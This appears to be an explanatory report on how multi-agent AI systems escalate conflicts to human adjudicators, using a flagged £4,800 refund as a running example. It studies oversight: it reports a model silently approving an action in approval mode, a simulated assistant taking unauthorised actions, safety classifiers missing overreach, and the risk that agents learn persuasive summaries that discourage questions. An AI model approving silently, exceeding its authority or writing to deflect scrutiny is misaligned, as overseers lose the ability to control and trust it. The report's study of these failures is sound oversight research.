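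In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 300 programming and database tasks, inserting three to five obstacles into each. An obstacle was a missing value, an ambiguous request or two requirements that contradict each other. Agents could ask a simulated colleague for help, who answered only questions that targeted an obstacle. Most obstacles became apparent only after the agent had started work. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the obstacles when it could explore the database and 11% when it could only read the task description. The drop was smallest for contradictory requirements, which often appear in the description itself.

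The table gives the results for models that were current in early 2026. A task counts as solved if one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model and task | Solved with full information | Solved when the agent had to ask | Obstacles resolved | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
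| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4, programming | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, programming | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |

The fall in solved tasks overstates how poor the agents' judgement was, because an agent had to resolve every obstacle to solve a task. The share of obstacles resolved is a better guide to escalation, but agents still missed between two-fifths and six-sevenths of them. Training can help. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking relevant questions, it improved at both asking and solving tasks, including in the domain it had not trained on. However, the benchmark measures only requests for information. Its simulated colleague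 always has the answer, and agents never have to recognise that they lack the authority to decide even when they have all the relevant information.

An organisation can still let its agents request additional reviews, as long as they cannot cancel any that the governance layer requires. This applies Seck's upward-only principle to the triggers for escalation. The drawback is that people spend time on unnecessary requests.

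Software can also look for conflict by comparing several agents. In *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) propose that a system should examine why agents disagree before it takes a majority vote. They had five copies of one model decide whether to keep or remove each of 600 online comments from a hate speech research collection. Each copy had a different outlook, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. The researchers sorted the comments by how similar the copies' written reasons were, then checked how much human readers had disagreed about the same comments, on a scale from 0 to 1.

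| Agents' reasons | Agents' decisions | Proposed response | Comments | Mean human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Mostly agree | Decide automatically, keep the different explanations | 118 | 0.351 |
| Similar | Mostly agree | Decide automatically | 24 | 0.638 |
| Different | Split | Seek more context | 382 | 0.751 |
| Similar | Split | Escalate to a person | 76 | 0.782 |

When agents describe a case similarly but decide differently, Wawer and Chudziak suspect a conflict of values that more information would not resolve. Human readers did disagree most about those comments, but only slightly more than about the comments for which the system would seek context. They also disagreed a good deal about the 24 comments that the proposal would settle automatically because the agents gave similar reasons and reached the same decision. When used to flag comments that divide people,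 the categories had an F1 score of 0.548, compared with 0.503 for a measure of how much the reasons differ and 0.401 for chance, but six in ten of their flags were false alarms. Wawer and Chudziak call the check preliminary and put more weight on the ordering than on the scores. It tests whether the categories follow human disagreement, not whether escalating cases by them leads to better decisions.

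Wawer and Chudziak's scheme would probably misroute the £4,800 refund. The refund agent would cite the returned goods and a deadline, and the fraud agent would cite a flag. When agents differ in both their reasons and their decisions, the default is to get more context, but this conflict remains even when all the facts are known. The scheme also allows fixed rules to override the defaults, and one of these rules escalates any case that involves a legal requirement. That rule would send the refund to a person, provided that somebody has told the system about the deadline.

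## What happens to an action while it waits for a decision

Once the governance layer escalates the £4,800 refund, it has to hold the payment and keep track of it. Somebody with the right authority must see the case before midnight. The software must then carry out the decision, although some facts may have changed during the wait.

### Suspending the refund

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes this step as part of a larger design. One component, the reasoning plane, decides what an agent may do. Four other planes enforce its decisions in the network, the identity system, the machine that runs the agent and the data stores. The reasoning plane can interrupt an agent in six ways instead of giving a plain yes or no.

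| Operation | Effect |
|---|---|
| Pause | Stops the agent until a condition holds or an optional timeout passes |
| Escalate | Passes the decision to a higher authority and stops the agent until the answer arrives |
| Narrow | Lets the agent continue with fewer permissions |
| Modify | Rewrites the proposed action |
| Defer | Waits for a condition until a deadline, then decides again |
| Rollback | Returns the agent to an earlier checkpoint and reverses completed actions where possible |

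Escalate takes three inputs: the execution state, the context of the case and the target authority. The execution state is a saved record of the point the agent had reached. For a payment about to leave the system, it includes the full payment instruction, a checkpoint from just before the payment and an idempotency token. The token is a one-time reference that lets the payment system recognise a repeated instruction and avoid paying twice. The target authority may be a person, an agent with more authority or an external workflow. Escalate registers the case as pending with that authority, and the agent stays suspended until a response arrives.

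The adjudicator responds with one of the same six operations, and could, for example, modify the refund so that it goes to a different card or escalate it further. Plain approval is not one of the six, although Tallam treats permitting and denying as limiting cases and gives an example in which a person accepts or rejects.

*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) gives the adjudicator a more explicit set of choices, including approval, approval with constraints, redirection to another action, termination and deferral. It is an individual's proposal to the Internet's main standards body, which has not endorsed it. If the laws of two countries conflict and no action satisfies both, the software rejects a bare approval. The same restriction would make sense for the refund, because the word "approved" does not record which rule the adjudicator set aside. Sato's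 own example is less convincing, because it starts by supposing that no contract amendment could satisfy both countries' laws, and then a lawyer redirects the agent to one that does.

Tallam's Escalate operation has no time limit, whereas Pause can have one and Defer must have one. Under that definition, the refund could stay pending forever. Tallam allows one operation to lead to another, so a designer could add a deadline from outside. A trial version of the decision engine took 5 to 15 microseconds on average per decision, but the trial simulated the agent and the enforcement planes, and none of the reported measurements involved waiting for a person.

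### What the adjudicator needs to see

An adjudicator may first hear of the case when the alert arrives. *The Escalation Trap* asks for a record of what the agent requested, which authorities the governance layer consulted and how they conflicted. Sato specifies many more fields, including the reason for the rule that sent the case to a person, the deadline for reviewing that rule, and the actions open to the agent if the adjudicator approves. The enforcing software signs the record so that recipients can detect any changes made in transit. A signature does not show whether the entries are accurate, so the record should separate the agent's account from facts that other systems have confirmed.

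In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), nobody can change the review package once the software has created it, so an auditor can later establish what the adjudicator knew. If new facts arrive during the wait, the software can add them as dated entries without overwriting the old ones.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Suspended | Tuesday, 20:00 |
| Proposed action | Refund £4,800 for a returned camera to the card ending 4417 |
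| Agent's authority | Payments domain's refund scope, up to £5,000; permission expires at 21:30 |
| Rule in favour | The law requires repayment by the end of Tuesday |
| Rule against | No payment to a flagged account until somebody clears the flag; its purpose is to stop thieves from emptying customers' accounts |
| Why the software could not decide | The composition contract has no entry for refunds with a legal deadline |
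| Confirmed facts | The warehouse has the camera; on Monday evening somebody changed the account's password and delivery address |
| Unknown | Whether the customer made those changes |
| Already tried | The fraud system rechecked the flag; the customer did not answer the phone |
| Options | Pay; move the money to a holding account; refuse |
| Latest time for a decision | 23:30, leaving half an hour for checks and payment |
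| If nobody decides | Move the money to the holding account and report the missed deadline |
| Adjudicators, in order | Head of fraud, chief operating officer, chief executive, with one hour each |

Tallam admits that the five-plane design does not settle how to present such a case, and warns that people approve requests automatically when given too little context. The number of records a person can read carefully is a separate problem.

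### Choosing the adjudicator

Sempf wants escalation to follow the lines of authority rather than the lines along which agents hand each other work. The customer service manager who assigned the refund task, for example, can tell the agent which returns to process but has no authority over the fraud domain's rules. If the software accepted the manager's approval, it would bypass those rules without the agreement of anyone in charge of them.

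*A2H* (2026), a protocol for contact between agents and people, finds a person by skill and availability. In its example, an agent with a server problem searches a registry for someone who knows the software and is free, and finds an engineer. This works well for factual questions. A search for fraud expertise, however, would find an analyst who can judge whether the flag is right but may have no power to set the fraud rule aside.

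The retailer could arrange its adjudicators as a ladder, starting with an arbiter agent, a program that handles disputes between the other agents.

| Level | What it can do about the refund | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Arbiter agent | Fetch missing facts and complete the record | Set aside either rule |
| On-call fraud analyst | Clear the flag if it is wrong | Make an exception while it stands |
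| Head of fraud | Make an exception to the fraud rule | Release the retailer from its legal duty |
| Chief operating officer, or a committee over both domains | Decide which domain gives way | Change the law |
| Board | Change company policy | Meet before midnight |

A case should start at the lowest level that can settle it, which may be well above the bottom. When an agent comes across apparently illegal activity, Sato chooses who is told by the strength of the evidence. A suspicion goes to a compliance officer, a probable violation also goes to legal counsel, and an evident violation goes to both of them and a senior person.

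The head of fraud can end the conflict over the refund by granting an exception, since the payments domain already permits the payment. If she refuses, the legal duty still stands, and the case has to go to somebody with authority over both domains.

Banks use a control called maker-checker, in which one party proposes a transaction and another approves it. Tallam applies it to irreversible payments, with the agent as maker and a person as checker. Ripple, whose custody service stores digital assets for other firms, lets each client set a policy for how many approvals a transaction needs and which roles must give them. Any authorised checker can stop a transaction by rejecting it.

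A second approver guards against one person's mistake or dishonesty but does little to settle a conflict between domains. If the retailer needs approval from both the head of payments and the head of fraud, each may repeat the rule of their own domain. A second approver also makes a late answer more likely. If each person has an 80% chance of answering in time, both will do so in 64% of cases. If three people are instead asked in turn until one answers, the retailer gets an answer in 99.2% of cases. These figures assume that absences are independent, which is false on days like Christmas Eve, when many people are away at once.

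When an adjudicator is absent, the case should pass to somebody with at least as much authority over the question. The software has to check a deputy's scope, because delegation may have made it narrower than the absent person's. The chain should also skip any adjudicator with an interest in the outcome. Sato requires an identifier, a name and contact details for each person, and allows an individual timeout, but has no field for such an interest. Software can exclude the owner of the account or the analyst who set the flag, but adjudicators have to declare interests it can't detect, such as a family tie to the customer.

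A person's job can also give them a milder interest in the outcome. If the retailer judges its head of fraud by fraud losses and not by missed refund deadlines, she has a reason to refuse exceptions. If the retailer excluded her for that, it would have to exclude every domain owner. It can instead treat her decision as final when she grants an exception, since that runs against her interest, and send her refusals up to the chief operating officer.

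### Deadlines and fallback actions

Midnight is the deadline for the payment, so the deadline for the decision has to be earlier. Let $t$ be the time when the first adjudicator receives the case, $T_i$ the time allowed for person $i$, $e$ the time needed to check and carry out the decision, and $D$ the legal deadline. The chain fits if

$$t + \sum_i T_i + e \le D.$$

Suppose the head of fraud receives the refund at 20:02. If three people have an hour each to decide and the payment takes half an hour, the retailer could finish as late as 23:32. Adding a fourth person with an hour would move that past midnight.

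A fallback action is what the software does if nobody decides in time. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), the organisation chooses whether an action terminates or stays on hold when its approval times out. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* prescribes a safe default that the organisation's policy defines. Working out which default is safe for a given action is harder.

Denial suits requests that are easy to repeat, such as requests for file access. A hold suits an action that is dangerous but has no deadline, such as changing the bank details of a supplier whose next invoice is weeks away. Neither works well for the refund, because it has a legal deadline.

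A third fallback is to do only the reversible part of the action. The retailer can move £4,800 from its main account to a holding account it also owns. The fraud rule allows this because no money goes to the customer, and the finance department can reverse it. Before the first such case, the retailer's lawyers should settle whether the transfer counts as repayment. If it doesn't, the retailer still misses the deadline, but it can pay within minutes of a decision on Wednesday morning.

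Tallam sorts actions by whether the company can undo them completely, partly or not at all, and gives a sent email as an example of the last kind. A message promising the customer a refund therefore doesn't count as reversible, even though it costs nothing to send.

Allowing the action when time runs out is risky because anyone who knows the on-call rota could send a bad request at three in the morning and wait. It makes sense only where people have decided beforehand that acting would do less harm than not acting, as with cutting the power to an overheating battery. Whatever the system does at the deadline, the case should stay open until somebody decides it.

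### Other agents during the wait

While the refund is pending, the retailer's accounting agent could book it as paid and its messaging agent could tell the customer the money is on its way. The governance layer can prevent both by marking the refund as unconfirmed, so that state-aware arbitration halts any decision that depends on it.

Designs differ in how much work they stop. Sato blocks every change of state in the agent's session, which could hold up two hundred ordinary refunds because of one difficult case. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) has the agent carry on with other tasks and notifies it when the decision arrives. The agent may also plan alternatives in the meantime, and one of these can have the same effect as the suspended action. The refund agent might issue £4,800 in store credit, and the customer would receive the money twice if somebody then approved the refund.

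Tallam describes a customer support agent that needs approval for any action that pays out value, whether it uses the refund tool, a credit or some other route. The retailer can use the same idea to limit what it stops, with the governance layer holding every payout to the flagged account while the agent continues with other customers.

Agents elsewhere may depend on the refund too. In Sato's design, when an agent reports probable or evident illegal activity, the enforcing software passes the escalation to related sessions that it also controls. The draft lists the spread of a pending state across domains as an open issue.

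### Checking again before the action resumes

If an adjudicator approves the refund at 21:40, the system in *Agent-First Tool API* resumes the action from where it stopped. It uses the saved parameters, so the amount and recipient are still the ones the adjudicator approved. But the saved facts are an hour and forty minutes old, and the customer's bank may have returned the £4,800 in that time after a complaint.

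In *Faramesh* (2026), an approval changes the state that the rules take into account. The software then evaluates the action again, so the approval alone does not authorise it. The two approaches are compatible if the software keeps the action fixed and updates the facts.

A second evaluation helps only if some rule takes the approval into account. Otherwise the fraud rule blocks the refund again and the case returns to the adjudicator, possibly in an endless loop. Sato gives a sample rule that does this by forbidding an agent from completing a booking without the required human approval. The rule checks only whether an approval is present, which would be too loose for the retailer because an approval for one refund could let the next one through. The approval should name the payment, the amount and the rule it overrides, and it should expire.

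Permissions can change during the wait as well. In Tallam's design, every permission has an expiry time, and the engine discards expired ones before it decides. However, the engine checks whether the delegator had the authority to grant a permission at the time of delegation, not whether the delegator still has it. If the retailer withdrew the payments domain's authority over refunds at 21:00, the agent's permission would remain valid until it expired. Short expiry times limit the damage but require more frequent renewals.

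Tallam lists seven points at which the software can intervene, and the fifth is the last before an action takes effect. The refund waits at the fifth point, and the adjudicator's response applies to the saved state, so no later check would detect a changed fact before the money is sent. Whoever builds the system has to add a new evaluation after the approval.

### Three working designs

*AGENTREL04-BP01 Implement the arbiter agent pattern for coordinated multi-agent systems*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes an arbiter agent that becomes active only when another agent explicitly requests arbitration. The arbiter settles competition for resources by priority and contradictory decisions by confidence scores, and it responds to breaches of constraints with instructions to roll back. Its policies are stored separately so that staff can correct a bad one without reinstalling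 the arbiter. Conflicts it cannot resolve go to a person as a notification or a support ticket.

A refund agent that cannot see the flag would never request arbitration. When a request leads to escalation, AWS says the case should reach an operator, but doesn't specify which operator, with what information or by when. It also doesn't say what state the disputed action is in while the ticket is open.

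Microsoft's *Detect and resolve conflicts using GitHub-native arbitration* is a training unit about agents that write software. On GitHub, an agent submits a change as a pull request, which leaves the main code untouched until somebody merges it. The change can easily be suspended because other agents keep working from the main code. A file called CODEOWNERS assigns each folder to a team, whose members review any changes to it. The agents stop and escalate after two failed attempts to reconcile a change, after the same test failure occurs twice, or when two of them propose incompatible fixes for one problem. The reviewer receives a short report on the conflict, the attempts to resolve it and the options.

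Routing by ownership is close to routing by authority, but it depends on a correct ownership file. GitHub applies the last line that matches a changed file, and Microsoft's sample ends with a line that assigns everything to the core team, so security changes would go to the core team instead of the security team named earlier in the file. Microsoft gives no deadline, no rule for an absent owner and no procedure for a conflict between two owners. A required check tests each change against the main code, and it serves as a recheck if it runs again just before the merge.

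OpenIntent is a protocol for coordinating agents. In its *RFC-0003* (2026), a proposed specification, an agent requests arbitration with a reason and a list of options. The decision goes into a permanent record, along with the rationale, the evidence and the decision-maker's name. The specification has no field for a deadline or an intended adjudicator. *Governance & Arbitration*, OpenIntent's guide to the software, adds named approvers, timeouts and an "expired" status for requests that nobody answers. It doesn't specify what happens to the action once a request expires. The 24-hour timeout in its sample settings would end on Wednesday evening, long after the refund was due.

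The guide also offers a quorum, but its threshold counts the agents assigned to the work, so it cannot replace approval by two humans. Another OpenIntent example settles a conflict by choosing the version with the highest confidence score. Sempf's objection that confidence is not authority applies to this method.

OpenIntent uses leases to keep agents from changing the same piece of work at once. A lease gives one agent temporary control of part of a task. Every lease expires, so a crashed agent cannot block the others forever. But if an agent with a five-minute lease waits two hours for a decision, it loses that control unless something renews the lease.

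| | AWS | Microsoft | OpenIntent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Arbiter agent, then an unnamed operator | Team that owns the files | Approvers named in the settings, or a quorum of agents |
| Deadline | None given | None given | Optional timeout |
| If nobody answers | No rule | No rule | Request expires, with no rule for the next step |
| Check before resumption | None given | Test against the main code | None given |

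### The refund, hour by hour

The retailer in this run uses the record, the chain of adjudicators and the fallback described above.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:00 | The governance layer receives a Permit from payments and a Deny from fraud. It suspends the refund, saves the instruction with a one-time reference and holds all other payouts to the account. |
| 20:02 | The arbiter agent confirms that the flag still stands, completes the record and alerts the head of fraud. |
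| 21:02 | The head of fraud has not answered. The software alerts the chief operating officer. |
| 21:15 | The chief operating officer asks whether the card ending 4417 is the one that paid for the camera. |
| 21:25 | The payment system confirms that it is, and the arbiter agent adds the answer to the record. |
| 21:40 | She approves the refund to that card only, valid until 23:30, and sets aside the fraud rule for this payment. |
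| 21:41 | The fresh evaluation finds that the refund agent's permission expired at 21:30. The refund stays suspended. |
| 21:50 | The duty manager for payments renews the permission. The software evaluates the refund again, finds no other change and pays. |
| 21:51 | The refund's status changes to confirmed, and the accounting and messaging agents act on it. |
| 22:20 | The head of fraud replies and refuses the refund. |

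The chief operating officer's question produced a better answer than either rule. Someone who had taken over the account could change the password and delivery address, but would gain nothing from a refund to the customer's original card. The officer would have had to guess in a system that accepted only yes or no. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* lets an approver ask for more evidence, as she did.

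If she had not answered either, the chief executive would have had the case from 22:02 to 23:02. For the remaining 28 minutes, the software would have accepted a decision from any of the three, and at 23:30 it would have moved the money to the holding account.

The refusal at 22:20 has no effect, because the chief operating officer's decision had already closed the case. The software files the refusal with the record. The head of fraud can still argue that the exception was a mistake, and the retailer should hear her before it applies the same reasoning to the next flagged account.

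## How much human adjudicators can handle, and how well

The chief operating officer could spend 38 minutes on the £4,800 refund because no other case was waiting for her. A company whose agents make thousands of decisions a day has to plan for many cases at once, and for reviewers who have already read twenty cases that morning.

### Staffing and waiting times

Suppose the retailer's agents make 10,000 decisions a day and the governance layer escalates 1% of them, or 100 cases. If each case takes 12 minutes, a reviewer with six working hours a day can decide 30. The retailer therefore needs four reviewers. With three, the backlog would grow by ten cases every day.

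A small change in the escalation rate has a large effect on staffing. At 2%, the retailer needs seven reviewers. Adding agents also creates more opportunities for conflict. Ten agents form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, although many pairs will never meet. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents produce more than people can review.

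The agents' accuracy is a poor guide to how many human reviewers they need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76% reliability required people to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. If each system made 10,000 decisions a day and each person could review 30 a day, the first system would need 131 reviewers and the second would need 99.

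Having enough reviewers on average doesn't prevent delays, because cases arrive unevenly. The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer, who takes cases in order. Cases arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ an hour, and the reviewer can decide $\mu$ an hour on average, with some cases taking much longer than others. The average time from a case's arrival to its decision is

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}.$$

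At 12 minutes a case, $\mu$ is 5 cases an hour. In the same model, the chance that a case takes longer than $t$ hours is $e^{-(\mu-\lambda)t}$. The last column of the table uses a limit of three and a half hours, the time the refund's adjudicators had.

| Cases arriving per hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time to a decision | Cases taking over 3.5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 30 minutes | 0.1% |
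| 4 | 80% | 1 hour | 3% |
| 4.5 | 90% | 2 hours | 17% |
| 4.8 | 96% | 5 hours | 50% |

Going from 4 cases an hour to 4.8 adds 20% to the work but makes the average time five times as long. A reviewer can't save idle minutes for later, and at 4.8 cases an hour has almost no spare time to clear a cluster of arrivals. Taking urgent cases first would get many of those with deadlines decided in time, but the others would wait longer. The averages assume a queue that carries over from one day to the next. At 96% of capacity, it takes weeks to reach the five-hour average, so a manager may see waiting times rise gradually without any single bad day to explain it.

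Reviewers resolve cases much faster when they share a queue. The retailer's 100 cases over six hours come to about 4.2 an hour for each of its four reviewers. If each reviewer has a separate queue, a case takes 72 minutes on average. If all four share one queue, the standard formula for several servers gives about 24 minutes, because nobody sits idle while a colleague has a backlog. But reviewers can only share cases that all of them have the authority to decide. Exceptions to the fraud rule go to the head of fraud, so she has her own queue, which is the one most likely to delay a case like the refund.

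### Clearing a queue by changing a setting

The quickest way to shorten a five-hour wait is to escalate fewer cases. Suppose one reviewer handles all refunds above £500, and somebody raises the limit to £700. Arrivals fall from 4.8 an hour to 4, and the average time to a decision falls from five hours to one. The agents now decide roughly five refunds a day that used to go to a person, or some 1,200 over a working year. Nobody decided to give them that authority, a failure Sempf calls saturation. Turning human decisions into rules can also shorten the queue, but it requires somebody to decide what the agents may do.

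Individual users make the same transfer of authority through their settings. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to show a permission prompt by default before it ran a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. About 62% had switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change or delete nearly anything on a computer.

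*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval figured in 80 reports and uninformative prompts in 31, with some overlap. Because the sample includes only cases where something went wrong, it doesn't show how often automatic approval leads to harm. Programmers may take that risk with their own files, but an employee who automatically approves the retailer's refunds gives away authority that belongs to the company.

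*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. When Claude was set to "Needs approval", a language model sometimes approved an action without notifying the user. In one case, it approved the creation of an email draft. The result is similar to a person approving a request without reading it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if human approval is only a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the company's policy states.

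### Why people miss errors in systems that are usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and experience with a reliable system encourages it. A legal commentary on Mondaq, a website for law firms' articles, observes that when a system is right 99.7% of the time, doubting any one output can feel irrational. At that rate, a reviewer who decides 30 cases a day would see an error about once every eleven working days. Escalated cases are harder than average and should contain more errors, but after a long run of sound proposals, reviewers still learn that checking rarely finds a mistake.

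Reviewers can also lose the skill they need to check agents' decisions. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation takes over the routine work that keeps operators skilled, and leaves them to monitor the system and handle rare, difficult failures with little practice. At the retailer, a fraud analyst who examined fifty accounts a day learned how ordinary customers behaved. Once agents clear the ordinary accounts, the analyst sees only disputed ones and has little to compare them with.

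*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". It draws on research about earlier automation, studies of people who use chatbots, and users' own accounts. None of this evidence follows people who adjudicate agents' cases over several years, so the size of the loss among adjudicators is unknown. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents will learn to write smooth summaries that discourage questions.

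People can trust a system too little as well as too much. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, distinguished misuse, or relying on automation when one shouldn't, from disuse, or neglecting automation that would help. False alarms are a common cause of disuse. If nine in ten fraud flags are mistaken, an analyst may start clearing them all without looking, and the customer whose flag was correct loses money. Parasuraman and Riley also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a task without regard to what that leaves people to do.

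### How people approve and interrupt agents' actions

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most of the commands are harmless, so high approval rates don't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. A plan describes the whole task and comes at a natural point to object, whereas a permission prompt interrupts the work over one command.

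To find out how many dangerous commands people would catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier, an automated check that uses a language model, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

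The study has several weaknesses as evidence about adjudicators. The testers worked in a practice environment and had nothing to lose. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The company doesn't state whether it randomised when the dangerous prompt appeared, so the testers who saw it after 50 prompts may have been the ones who click quickly. Even so, the gap is too large to dismiss easily, and 17% is a low rate for people who had just started.

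Outside the test, Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. A language model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The programmers in a smaller experiment took longer over their reviews but still missed most errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code passed the basic checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the result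 at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Dissanayake and colleagues also tested whether a visible failure makes people more careful. Participants dealt with a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the task straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one faultless task came in between. The numbers are small, but the alertness seems to wear off quickly. Keyboard activity was a poor sign of attention, since participants who resolved a defect spent less of their time typing.

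Interviews show similar shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) spoke to 17 experienced developers and found that some treated test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners adjust their oversight to risk, trust and time pressure. It warns designers that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than what users want.

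Adjudicators who ask only whether an action is sensible will approve many that the agent had no authority to take. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve or reject each action allowed these seven 40% of the time. Of those participants, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which seems helpful but was unauthorised.

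Another group in Yan's study first set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for the group that approved everything, but allowed 67% of the overreaching actions that reached them. Some members of this group were recruited later and not randomly assigned, so the comparison is imperfect. It still counts against the idea that people will review carefully as soon as they have fewer requests.

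Experienced users often supervise by letting the agent work and stopping it when something looks wrong. Anthropic analysed millions of interactions for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). As The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with some 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in 9% of work steps compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, but part of the difference could be that people who reach 750 sessions were bolder from the start.

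In another collection of real Claude Code sessions, *SWE-chat* (2026) found that users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3%, a much lower share than in Anthropic's study. More often, users let the agent finish and then told it what to correct. That works for code, which a programmer can change again, but the retailer can't rely on it for refunds because the money may be gone before anyone can interrupt the payment.

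### What the law requires of the reviewer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that assess credit or select job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

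These duties do not yet apply. An amending law of July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as machinery, that already have their own safety laws (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The Act's list includes credit scoring but exempts the detection of financial fraud, so the retailer's two agents are probably outside Article 14.

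Data protection law covers more ordinary decisions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, human review takes a decision outside this rule only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data, so having an employee click a button is not enough. In the United Kingdom, the test under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is whether there is "meaningful human involvement" in the decision.

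It is debatable whether holding back £4,800 overnight is a significant effect, but a final refusal comes closer to being one. If the retailer relies on human involvement to satisfy the law, it needs enough reviewers to make that involvement real. With one reviewer for its 100 daily cases, each case would get 3.6 minutes. Neither law sets a minimum time, but a reviewer could hardly read the refund's record, ask about the card and wait for an answer in 3.6 minutes.

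### Green's objection and the replies

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, because research gave little reason to expect reviewers to notice an algorithm's mistakes reliably. Green also argued that the policies do harm. A promise of human review can make a flawed or contentious algorithm acceptable to the public, and when the algorithm fails, the front-line employee who approved its output is blamed instead of the people who chose it. He proposed that an agency should first have to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the planned oversight works, and then submit this case to public review.

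The experiments with coding agents fit the first part of Green's argument. Mitchell and colleagues agree with much of it but still want people to supervise agents while they run, because nobody can test every sequence of actions in advance. They ask developers and employers to support reviewers with better interfaces, breaks, training and suitable incentives. This is a fair reply to the claim that human oversight is bound to fail, but a weaker one to the charge that oversight legitimises flawed systems, since an employer can appoint a reviewer and advertise it without providing the support.

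Anthropic's results suggest replacing routine human approval with an automated classifier instead. In the company's earlier tests, however, the classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. It was least reliable at judging how far a permission extends, which matters for adjudication. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

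In *Human Agency at Machine Speed*, Sempf proposes that people design rules instead of reviewing individual decisions. He argues that inspection cannot keep up because a person reviews one decision at a time, while a single rule can govern 365,000 decisions a year if an agent acts a thousand times a day. He addresses blame by tracing each action to the person who designed the authority behind it. He also admits that a badly designed rule repeats its error just as often. His scheme still needs capable reviewers, because a person has to resolve every new kind of conflict. For high-risk systems, moving everyone to rule-writing would also not satisfy the AI Act, which requires that someone be able to override the system during use.

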